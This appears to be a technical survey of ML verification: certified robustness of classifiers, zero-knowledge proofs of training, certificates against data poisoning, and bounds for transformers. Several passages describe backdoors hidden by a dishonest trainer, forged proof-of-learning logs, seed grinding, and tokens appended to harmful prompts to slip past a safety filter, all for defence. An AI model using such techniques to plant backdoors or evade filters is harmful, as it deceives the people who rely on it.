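| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two levels out of 255. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, which partly explains the low accuracy on it.

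Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone used about 35 days of computing. The timeouts also make the first two rows hard to compare. On the test images, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network is harder to verify, but it may be the more robust of the two.

Randomized smoothing offers a rough comparison with certified training. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.43, so a smoothing certificate at radius 0.5 covers every such change. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at that radius, slightly less than the 66.0% for certified training. Certified training does much better for changes of 8/255, where the distance is 1.74. The smoothed classifiers that Sun, Mao and Vechev compared certified at most about 11% of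 images even at the smaller radius of 1.5.

Verification at these rates also limits what a dishonest trainer could hide. If a buyer verifies 66% of fresh test images, no trigger within the radius can work on those images, however the trainer produced the weights. Apart from sampling error, such a backdoor could affect at most about 34% of inputs, and the network already mislabels almost half of those. This assurance is much weaker than the one the halfspace verifier would give, but a buyer can obtain it today.

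### How much accuracy the proof costs

A network that labels 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly is poor by ordinary standards, since networks trained without regard to robustness exceed 90%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from requiring robustness at all, and some from requiring that a verifier can prove it. Melis and colleagues provide figures that help separate the two. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, one by adversarial training and one by certified training, and attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. All figures are percentages.

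| Images and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67 | 72.41 | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55 | 41.99 | About 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78 | 33.16 | About 0 |
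| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

Melis and colleagues tried to verify ten images for each adversarially trained network, with 1,000 seconds for each, and proved none robust. These zeros are rough estimates, because ten failures out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

At 8/255, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on the test images is at most 42.0%, because the attacks succeeded on the rest. The certified network's is at least 35.8%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about six percentage points lower, but its standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower. Whether the certified network is the better choice depends on how often the buyer expects attacks.

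Results also depend on the task. Melis and colleagues certified 93.98% of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, and lost less than one point of standard accuracy compared with adversarial training. The digits are nearly black and white, so a network can ignore even large changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, which would not work for colour photographs.

The large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably comes mostly from the networks and the ways of training them, rather than from the photographs themselves. A change of 8/255 rarely affects what a person sees, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible.

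Results from other architectures support this view. SortNet, a network whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy at 8/255. Both figures are better than those of the certified network in the table. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at that radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of the ReLU networks.

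### How much comes from tuning

Certified training has many settings, such as the weight α, the learning rate and how quickly the radius grows from zero at the start of training. Researchers have usually reported one configuration per method, which makes it hard to tell a better method from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead ran an automated search with 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. They kept the configurations that no other beat on both standard and certified accuracy, known as the Pareto front.

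Older methods performed better than earlier results had suggested. For CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, the search found a configuration with 76.3% standard and 60.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 67.6% and 57.1% in an earlier benchmark.

Years of new methods have made little difference at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Well-tuned plain IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.35% and a standard accuracy of 50.98%, compared with 35.27% and 54.18% for MTL-IBP. Both are on the combined Pareto front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

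Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images. The main experiments in this study did the same to allow comparison. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Some of the gap may be due to having fewer images to train on, since the validation images came out of the training set.

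Verification adds to the time such comparisons take. Checking the best SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing the Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than rely on longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

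### Learning from a robust teacher

The newest methods try to recover some of the accuracy that adversarially trained networks have. Melis and colleagues do this by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Their teacher is an adversarially trained network that nobody can certify. The student receives an altered image and is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original. A second term in the loss, computed with IBP, keeps the student easy to verify.

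The teacher's probabilities give the student a more moderate target than labels do. If an image is simply labeled "cat", the loss keeps falling as the score for "cat" rises above the others, so no finite difference between the scores is best. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 9% to "dog", the best difference between those two scores is ln(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3. Melis and colleagues suggest that the moderate target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bound propagation (IBP).

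Their method reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. The average gain over the best earlier ReLU networks in their comparison was 0.37 percentage points. That is hard to distinguish from chance, since Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Through tuning alone, Kaulen and colleagues also found a SABR configuration with 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, both higher than the distilled student's.

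De Palma's distillation method trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its final probabilities. It keeps more standard accuracy, 81.55% on CIFAR-10, and its certified accuracy is 64.60% for perturbations of up to 2/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained it in their own setup, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%, though they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the difference. De Palma also reports that distillation adds noticeable computing time to training or verification.

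### Control policies

The gains look larger for controllers, such as a network that steers a drone. A controller's output affects its next input, so a small measurement error can grow from step to step. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Wendl, Koller and colleagues, addresses this during reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Their method passes the whole set of possible measurements through the network at once and penalises the network when the resulting set of actions is large. Each action in the set contributes its own gradient, which balances performance against robustness.

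Verifiers could prove properties of controllers trained to be verifiable for input perturbations up to nine times larger than for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't train for robustness, so it is an easier baseline to beat than the ones in comparisons between certified image classifiers. Still, a ninefold increase may be enough to cover the errors of a real sensor.

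## Checking the training run: proofs of honest training and limits on poisoned data

A bank that orders a verifiable model can check the finished network without knowing how Snoogle trained it. But the bank needs access to the training run if it wants to check that Snoogle applied the agreed method to the agreed data, for instance to rule out a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. It also needs this access to find out whether tampering with a few training records would have changed a decision.

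Cryptographic proofs of training check how a model was trained, while certificates against data poisoning address tampering with the training data. Neither can replace the other, because a proof of training can be valid even if half the records are false, and a poisoning certificate gives no assurance if Snoogle secretly trained the model in some other way.

### Proving every update

A proof of training starts with commitments, like the one Snoogle made to its weights in PANDA. One common form is a Merkle tree. Snoogle hashes each record into a short fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one remains. To show later that a record was among a million committed ones, Snoogle needs to reveal only about 20 other fingerprints.

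1. Snoogle publishes commitments to the training data, the starting weights and the source of its random choices.
2. For each update, it commits to the new weights and proves that they follow from the old weights and the next batch of data. The proof covers the forward pass, which computes the model's scores, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and the change to the weights.
3. It merges the proofs of the separate updates into one proof for the whole run.

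*ZKBoost* (2026) proves the training of XGBoost models, a kind of decision-tree ensemble often used for tables such as loan files. Under its definition of the guarantee, anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that match the commitments, and the stated algorithm must turn that dataset into that model. The data and the weights stay secret, but the training method usually doesn't, because the program that checks the proof encodes it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. This is a problem for Snoogle if the method is its trade secret.

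Most of the computation in an update is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the bank check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose Snoogle claims that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. It labels each number with two bits, so that *f*(0,0) = 3, *f*(0,1) = 1, *f*(1,0) = 4 and *f*(1,1) = 2. The formula *f*(*a*, *b*) = 3 + *a* − 2*b* gives these four values, and it can also be evaluated when *a* and *b* are numbers other than 0 and 1.

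1. Snoogle adds *f*(*a*, 0) and *f*(*a*, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2*a*. The bank checks that its values at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The bank picks a random *a*, say 5, where that formula gives 14. Snoogle sends *f*(5, *b*) = 8 − 2*b*, and the bank checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 6, add up to 14.
3. The bank picks a random *b*, say 7, where the new formula gives −6. Snoogle uses its commitment to prove that *f*(5, 7) is indeed −6.

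If the claimed sum had been 11, Snoogle would have had to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random *a* would almost certainly leave Snoogle with another false value to prove in step 2, and so on until a false value failed the check against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. For functions such as exponentials, which don't reduce to sums and products, Snoogle proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

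These proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime, so they cover training in fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that graphics processors train in floating point, which is a different computation. The proof would apply to the delivered model only if Snoogle delivered the model trained in fixed point.

### Who picks the random seed

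A training program usually derives all its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, from one number called the seed. If Snoogle may pick the seed, it can train many models honestly, keep the one it likes best, and give a proof for that run. Tan, Gascón and colleagues tested this in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* by training 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds. Choosing among them could switch as many as 13.4% of a reference model's confident predictions to the opposite class. Their definition of "confident" is loose enough to include a probability of 56%, but borderline loan applications are the ones a cheat would want to change.

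The bank can prevent this by supplying the seed after Snoogle has committed to the data. If Snoogle knew the seed in advance, it could choose the data to suit it. This doesn't work with many customers, because Snoogle can't retrain the model for each one. Computing the seed from the commitment isn't safe, because a commitment contains random padding that hides its contents, and Snoogle can try new padding until it gets a seed it likes. Computing the seed by hashing the data directly prevents this, but Snoogle must then prove in zero knowledge that it hashed the right data, which adds a lot of work. A public source of randomness avoids both problems, if everybody trusts it.

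For some models, Tan and colleagues make the seed irrelevant. Their method applies when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards at no less than a known rate in every direction. Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, has this property if the loss includes a penalty on large weights. Let *w* be the delivered weights, *w*\* the best possible ones and λ the strength of the penalty. Then

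‖*w* − *w*\*‖ ≤ ‖gradient of the loss at *w*‖ / λ

The gradient is zero at the lowest point, and its length elsewhere is at least λ times the distance from that point. If λ is 0.5 and the gradient has length 0.001, the delivered weights are within 0.002 of the best ones, regardless of the seed or number of updates Snoogle used. Snoogle proves only the size of the final gradient. For the models that Tan and colleagues tested, the statement to prove was up to 246 times smaller than one covering the whole run in one standard encoding, and up to 5 times smaller in another. Ordinary deep networks have no single lowest point, so the bank still needs an honestly chosen seed for them.

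### What the proofs cost

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which can prove that an image classifier with 10 million parameters was trained as claimed. The proof is 1.36 megabytes regardless of the number of updates, and a verifier can check it in a tenth of a second. But generating the proof takes 22 minutes per update, or about 15 according to later papers. At 22 minutes, a run of 100,000 updates would take more than four years to prove on one machine.

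Later systems are faster or handle larger models. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) covers recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) covers federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

For large language models, researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that such updates were computed correctly for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also merges the proofs of all the updates into one.

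| Source | Model | Proving time per update | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes for 16 images | 0.1 seconds |
| Li and Fan | Recurrent text model, 12 million | 70 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3 to 13 billion, LoRA | 2 to 4 minutes for one text, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments | 2 to 4 seconds |
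| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, LoRA | 17 to 31 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds |
| Bontekoe and colleagues | LeNet, a small image classifier, trained by several parties | About 150 seconds per round | Not stated |

The rows cover different hardware and kinds of network, so parameter counts are a poor guide to the work involved. An earlier system, zkDL, proved an update of an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, in under a second. Kaizen takes longer partly because its image classifier uses each weight at many positions in the image.

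Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured Liao and colleagues' system again. Wang worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent test. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving an update took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the update itself, depending on the length of the text. At the upper end, fine-tuning on 10,000 texts, one at a time, takes about four minutes without proofs and 29 days with them. Proving that each update used the committed base weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, because those weights never change.

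Proofs that take this much computation are practical for a small fine-tuning job but not for training a large model from scratch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only a sample of the updates. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device on the network would record the traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick updates at random for the developer to rerun and prove, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the original run.

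They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs themselves. The largest item is making the training exactly repeatable, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in measurements with a model of 7 billion parameters. Most of the rest is still a plan, with thirteen open problems, and a first working version is about three years away.

Sampling also makes the guarantee probabilistic. A set of 1,000 random checks is almost certain to catch a developer that falsifies 1% of its updates, but has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching one that falsifies one update in a million. The plan includes a separate proof for the start of the run, where the known backdoors in random numbers would be.

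### Training logs

Before these systems, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a kind of evidence that requires much less computation. The trainer saves the weights every *k* updates and records which data it used in between. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next *k* updates, and compares the result with the next saved set. To save work, the verifier repeats only some stretches, such as those where the weights changed most.

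Because rounding varies from run to run, the two results almost never match exactly, so the verifier has to accept any result within some distance of the saved one. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several who had worked on the original proposal, showed that a dishonest trainer can forge an acceptable log with much less computation than real training. The forgery exploits this tolerance and the rule for selecting which stretches to check. The paper also explained that a better threshold is hard to find because, without an exact model of how rounding noise spreads through training, nobody knows how small the tolerance can be before honest trainers start to fail. Whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to invent a plausible history is an open problem in learning theory.

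*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that take less compute and that a verifier can run on every segment of the training log. One checks for signs that the model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. These tests make forgery harder but have not been proven to make it impossible.

### Paying somebody else to repeat the training

The bank can get a firmer guarantee by giving the same job to two providers, as long as at least one is honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bank can settle a disagreement between them without repeating the training.

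1. Each provider sends hashes of 100 checkpoints. The bank finds the first one where the hashes differ, which confines the disagreement to 10,000 updates.
2. The providers rerun that stretch and send 100 hashes from within it, which leaves 100 updates. One more round leaves a single update.
3. For that update, each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication. The bank recomputes the first operation where they disagree and learns which provider was wrong.

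The providers repeat only about 1% of the training, and the bank does a small fraction of one update. But the bank has to pay for the training twice, and it needs the training data and the starting weights, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep secret. If both providers cheat in the same way, their results match and the bank doesn't detect the cheating.

Honest providers must also get results that match to the last bit, even on different hardware. Arun and colleagues wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and the training of a language model with about a billion parameters by about 60%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a smaller slowdown, but for repeating a run on one type of processor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead computes with more digits than necessary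 and rounds the results, which removes nearly all the small differences between machines. Two machines could still round a number differently when it falls close to a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded the number.

Using two providers takes less than ten times as much computation in total as the training alone, compared with thousands of times as much for a cryptographic proof. For a bank that can share its data with two competing companies, using two providers seems the better choice today.

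### What correct execution leaves open

Even a perfect proof of training doesn't make the model accurate or robust. In their 2020 paper on verifying accuracy, Goldwasser and colleagues explain that such a proof can't detect skewed or low-quality training data, whether the provider used it deliberately or by accident.

Goldwasser and colleagues add in their backdoor paper that proofs of honest training suit a customer who already knows what to run and lacks only the computing power. A bank that hires a provider for its expertise lets the provider choose the training method, so a proof that the provider followed that method is much less reassuring.

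*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) verifies a finished language model's performance rather than its training. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens (word fragments), proving the main operations takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. Despite the "proof of training" in its title, the method is a private accuracy test and provides no evidence about the training data or the random choices made during training.

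Some systems restrict which data a training run can use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* rejects a run that includes records outside an approved collection, and *Falafel* relies on a trusted auditor to vouch for each party's data. These checks establish where a record came from but not whether it is accurate. If the bank's data supplier sold it 15 invented repayment histories, those records are in the approved collection too, and the proof still verifies. Alam and Saalmann note that cryptography can make a party follow the protocol but can't stop it from using false data.

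### Letting 100 models vote

The bank can't tell which records are false, but it can try to keep a few false ones from doing harm. The simplest method is to split the data into 100 separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. Suppose 70 vote to approve an application and 30 vote to refuse it.

An altered record can affect only the model trained on its part. In the worst case that model switches sides, which takes one vote from the majority and gives it to the minority. After 19 alterations the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the application is still approved. The 20th could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result survives *k* altered records as long as

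*a* − *b* > 2*k*

The argument holds however the models work and whatever the attacker wrote in the records, even if the attacker tampered with the data before the bank collected it. Any clean version of the dataset that differs in at most 19 records would have given the same result, so the bank doesn't need to have seen the clean version.

The count of 19 assumes that an altered record stays in its part. If the bank assigns records to parts by a fingerprint of their contents, an alteration can move a record to another part and affect two models, which lowers the count to nine. The models must also be fully separate. If Snoogle starts all 100 from one network trained on the whole dataset, or uses the whole dataset to tune their settings, a single bad record can affect every vote. Each model's random choices must also be fixed in advance, or a change in one part could alter the other models'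 seeds.

The bank can't confirm this separation by inspecting the finished models, so it needs a proof of training or a second provider. There needn't be much more training to check, because training 100 models, each on 1% of the data, takes about as many updates in total as training one model on all of it, but each decision then requires 100 model runs.

A larger drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi introduced this method for deep networks in 2021. For handwritten digits, they certified at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted training images. For CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, or about 0.02% of its 50,000 training images. Digits can be learned from a very small part of the data, so the data can be split into many more parts, which gives many more votes.

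### Bounding every weight that training could reach

Interval arithmetic, which verifiers use to bound a network's outputs, can also bound its weights. A program runs the ordinary training procedure but stores a lower and an upper limit for each weight, which hold whatever an attacker did to at most *n* training examples. At each update, it computes the range of possible gradients and widens the limits to cover it. Trainers often cap the size of each example's gradient. With a cap of 1 and batches of 100, replacing one example in a batch can move the average gradient by at most 0.02. After training, the program computes the network's possible answers to an input for all weights within their limits. If it finds the same answer for all of them, no such attack could have changed that answer.

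Sosnin and colleagues published a general method of this kind in 2024 and tested it on energy consumption, medical images and driving. It certifies a single model trained on all the data, so the bank doesn't have to split its records. It also covers an attacker who poisons training records and then changes the application to trigger a backdoor, because the program can let both the application and the weights vary.

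The difficulty is that the limits spread apart as training goes on. Take a model with a single weight *w* that learns the share of 1,000 past customers who repaid, which is 90%. It starts at 0, and each update adds 0.1 × (share − *w*). An attacker who alters 10 records can move the share to anywhere between 0.89 and 0.91, so the true range of *w* is never wider than 0.02. For the upper limit, however, interval arithmetic combines the highest *w* so far with the largest possible increase, which occurs when *w* is lowest. The width of the range therefore changes by

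new width = 1.1 × old width + 0.002

After 10 updates the computed range is 0.03 wide, and after 50 it is 2.3 wide, although *w* always lies between 0 and 1. As with the two-neuron function, the calculation ignores that both occurrences of *w* have the same value.

In this example, rewriting the update as 0.9 × *w* + 0.1 × share solves the problem, because *w* then appears only once and the width stays below 0.02. In a deep network, the gradient depends on all the weights in a complicated way, and no such rewriting is available. Tighter relaxations help, but they take more computation at every update. For now, the approach suits small networks, short runs and fine-tuning better than long training from scratch.

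### A few records that prove a prediction

Voting and weight bounds certify that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) study certificates that a prediction is correct. They assume that the true labels follow some rule in a known class and that at most *b* training examples are corrupted. A small set of training examples certifies a label for a new input if every rule in the class that makes at most *b* mistakes on the set gives the input that label. The true rule makes at most *b* mistakes on the set, so the label must be correct.

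Suppose the true rule approves everyone whose credit score is above some unknown cutoff, and a new applicant has a score of 700. If no record is corrupt, one past customer who repaid with a score of 680 is enough to prove that the rule approves the applicant. If up to 19 records may be false, 20 such customers are enough, because the rule would reject the applicant only if the cutoff were at least 700, and then all 20 records would have to be false.

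For rules that weigh *d* features and approve if the total is positive, the certificate treats each customer's file as a list of *d* numbers, with the signs reversed for customers who defaulted. Every rule that fits the records gives each of these lists a total of at least zero. If the new application is a sum of positive multiples of some of the lists, its total can't be negative either. By Carathéodory's theorem, whenever such a combination exists, *d* of the lists are enough. With 20 features, the bank could justify an approval by citing 20 past customers, and anyone could check it by multiplying and adding.

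To allow for 19 false records, the bank could present 20 such groups with no customer in common, 400 records in all. A rule that refused the applicant would have to be wrong about at least one customer in each group, so it would make at least 20 mistakes. Results by Blum and colleagues imply that no smaller certificate is enough in the worst case.

Other classes can need far larger certificates. Suppose exactly one of *n* possible inputs has a positive label. To prove that a given input is the positive one, the certificate must include the other *n* − 1 inputs, all labelled negative. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so VC dimension doesn't predict certificate size. Blum and colleagues showed that the hollow star number does. With no corruption, this is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no rule in the class fits, but where removing any one example leaves a set that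 some rule fits. The largest certificate a class can require has one example fewer. They extended both the definition and the theorem to *b* corrupted examples.

Some inputs have no certificate because rules that fit the training data classify them differently. Inputs near the boundary between approval and refusal need more training data before they can be certified.

The assumption about the true rule is hard to meet in credit. People with identical files can have different outcomes, so even the best rule gets some of them wrong, and each of those counts as corrupted. If the best rule is wrong about 10% of 100,000 past customers, *b* has to be at least 10,000 even without an attacker. The theory fits better where the inputs fully determine the labels.

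### How many bad records to allow for

All three kinds of poisoning certificate depend on a limit that somebody has to supply.

| Method | Assumption about bad records | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | None | The model came from the committed data |
| Voting | Fewer than half the lead in votes | The decision doesn't depend on them |
| Weight bounds | At most *n*, chosen before the calculation | The decision doesn't depend on them |
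| Short certificates | At most *b*, and a rule in the class fits all the others | The decision is correct |

The bank can't tell from the data how many records are false, but it may know where they came from. If a doubtful supplier contributed 15 records, a certificate for up to 19 false records covers anything that supplier could have done. The certificate doesn't help if the supplier contributed 5,000.

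The bank can improve on this by giving each supplier's records to a single model instead of spreading them over all 100. A dishonest supplier then controls at most one vote, however many records it invents. If the vote is 70 to 30, even 19 dishonest suppliers cannot change the decision, provided they really are separate companies.

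## Language models: what has been proved and what cannot yet be stated

The certificates so far concern models that pick from a short list of labels or output a few numbers. Suppose the bank now wants an assistant that answers customers in ordinary language. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each position. Before anyone can prove such a model robust, they have to define which questions mean the same thing and which answers are acceptable.

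### A box around paraphrases

Verifiers can already work with text if a small classifier makes the decision. The verification competition's safeNLP benchmark has two such classifiers. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical queries. Each takes as input a sentence represented by 30 numbers, which come from a separate language model, Sentence-BERT.

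Kaulen and colleagues describe how the designers turned sentences into properties:

1. Take a sentence that should get the positive label, and generate variants that are meant to keep its meaning by changing characters or words.
2. Convert the variants into vectors with Sentence-BERT.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the positive label.

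The benchmark has 1,080 such boxes with 20 seconds for each, which uses up exactly the competition's limit of six hours.

The proof covers the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, so it doesn't establish where Sentence-BERT will place a new wording. Suppose the designers built the box from 20 paraphrases, a new paraphrase comes from the same generator, and the 30 coordinates vary independently. In each coordinate, the new value has a 2/21 chance of being the lowest or highest of the 21, and so of falling outside the box. The chance that the new paraphrase lies inside the box is therefore (19/21)^30, or about 5%. With 100 paraphrases the chance is about 55%, and reaching 90% takes about 570. Real customers' questions may fall inside the box less often, because customers don't phrase questions the way the generator does.

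A box can also be too large. In 30 dimensions it has about a billion corners, so most of it is far from any of the paraphrases, and it may contain sentences that mean something else. A proof would then guarantee the wrong label for those sentences.

### Bounds for a whole transformer

To close the gap left by Sentence-BERT, a verifier would have to bound a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presented the first method for this. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) report in *NLP Verification* that a later method, DeepT, handled much larger networks. DeepT uses zonotopes, shapes like boxes with slanted sides, to track how several quantities vary together.

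*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for all of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 blocks, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Today's leading models are probably thousands of times larger. The method uses the network's slopes at an input to approximate its behavior nearby, then widens the result by a safety factor. For perturbations of size 0.002, it certified that the next token would stay the same for 20 of 50 texts but could not prove this for the other 30.

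The researchers chose the safety factor by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the share was 54%, but some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, they found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. Those checks used only 150 different texts, so the true failure rate could still be about 2%. This is good evidence that the bounds usually hold, but weaker than the soundness proofs behind tools such as α,β-CROWN.

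The perturbation is also too small to matter for paraphrases. It applies to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Replacing one word with another usually changes those numbers by far more than 0.002, so the certified region probably contains no other sentence.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym from WordNet, a standard database of word meanings. GPT-2's next token changed in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove that the token stays the same in those cases.

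One way to cover many word replacements at once is to enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a region and combine the regions. This avoids listing about 10^19 combinations for a 20-word sentence with eight alternatives per word. But existing verifiers can't carry these regions through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff verified single layers and proposed joining the proofs. For each block, a verifier would show that every input in a certain box produces an output inside the next block's box. If this worked for every block, the joined proofs would cover the whole model. So far the boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer.

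### Why attention and length loosen the bounds

Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average. A function called softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose two tokens both carry the value 10, and their scores can each be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The average is always 10, but interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

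Better methods use the fact that the weights add up to 1, but they still approximate. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that softmax and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, involve exponentials and divisions that linear arithmetic can't represent exactly. The products inside attention, which also made the competition's vision transformers hard to verify, loosen the bounds too. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) addresses the resulting false alarms. The errors also multiply with depth. If every block made the bounds twice as wide as necessary, GPT-2's 12 blocks would make them 4,096 times as wide as necessary.

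Long inputs cause a similar problem in recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the certified radius, the largest change to one token's embedding that could be certified, at different distances from the output. For two common designs, GRU and LSTM, the interval method's radius at 128 tokens was at most a thousandth of its radius next to the output. The radius shrank more slowly with zonotopes, but they took 19 to 35 times as much computation at 1,024 tokens. At that distance, they kept a tenth of the original radius on 24% of documents for the LSTM and on none for the GRU.

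The interval bounds did not collapse for Mamba and a related design, and a small example suggests why. Suppose a model's summary consists of two numbers, each between −1 and 1, which the model rotates by 45 degrees at every step. The region of possible values only turns, but an upright box around it must grow by a factor of √2 at each step, so after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times too wide. If the model instead multiplies each number by its own positive factor, the upright box stays exact. A buyer who needs proofs about long texts might therefore do better with a different architecture than with a better verifier.

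Generating an answer adds another difficulty, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. To certify a ten-token answer, a verifier has to certify ten choices in a row. If each certification succeeded independently 40% of the time, all ten would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. When the verifier can't rule out a second token at some position, it has to follow both continuations, and with two possibilities at each of 50 positions there are about 10^15 answers to consider.

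### Defences that limit the edits

Some certified defences prove a claim about a procedure built around the network instead of bounding the network itself. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues proposed one for a filter that detects harmful prompts. The defence erases parts of the prompt in every permitted way, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

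If somebody adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. So if the filter flags the original, the defence rejects the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are. The buyer can estimate how often the guarantee applies by measuring what share of unaltered harmful prompts the filter catches.

The computation required depends on where the additions may be. The figures below are for a 100-token prompt. The last column is calculated assuming that the filter wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 and that its errors are independent.

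| Additions covered | Filter runs | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 | Nearly all |

Errors on similar texts are not independent, so the true rates should be lower, but the number of filter runs is exact. Ladner and Althoff cite this work when noting that certified defences scale poorly. The guarantee also covers only additions, so it does not apply to a reworded harmful request.

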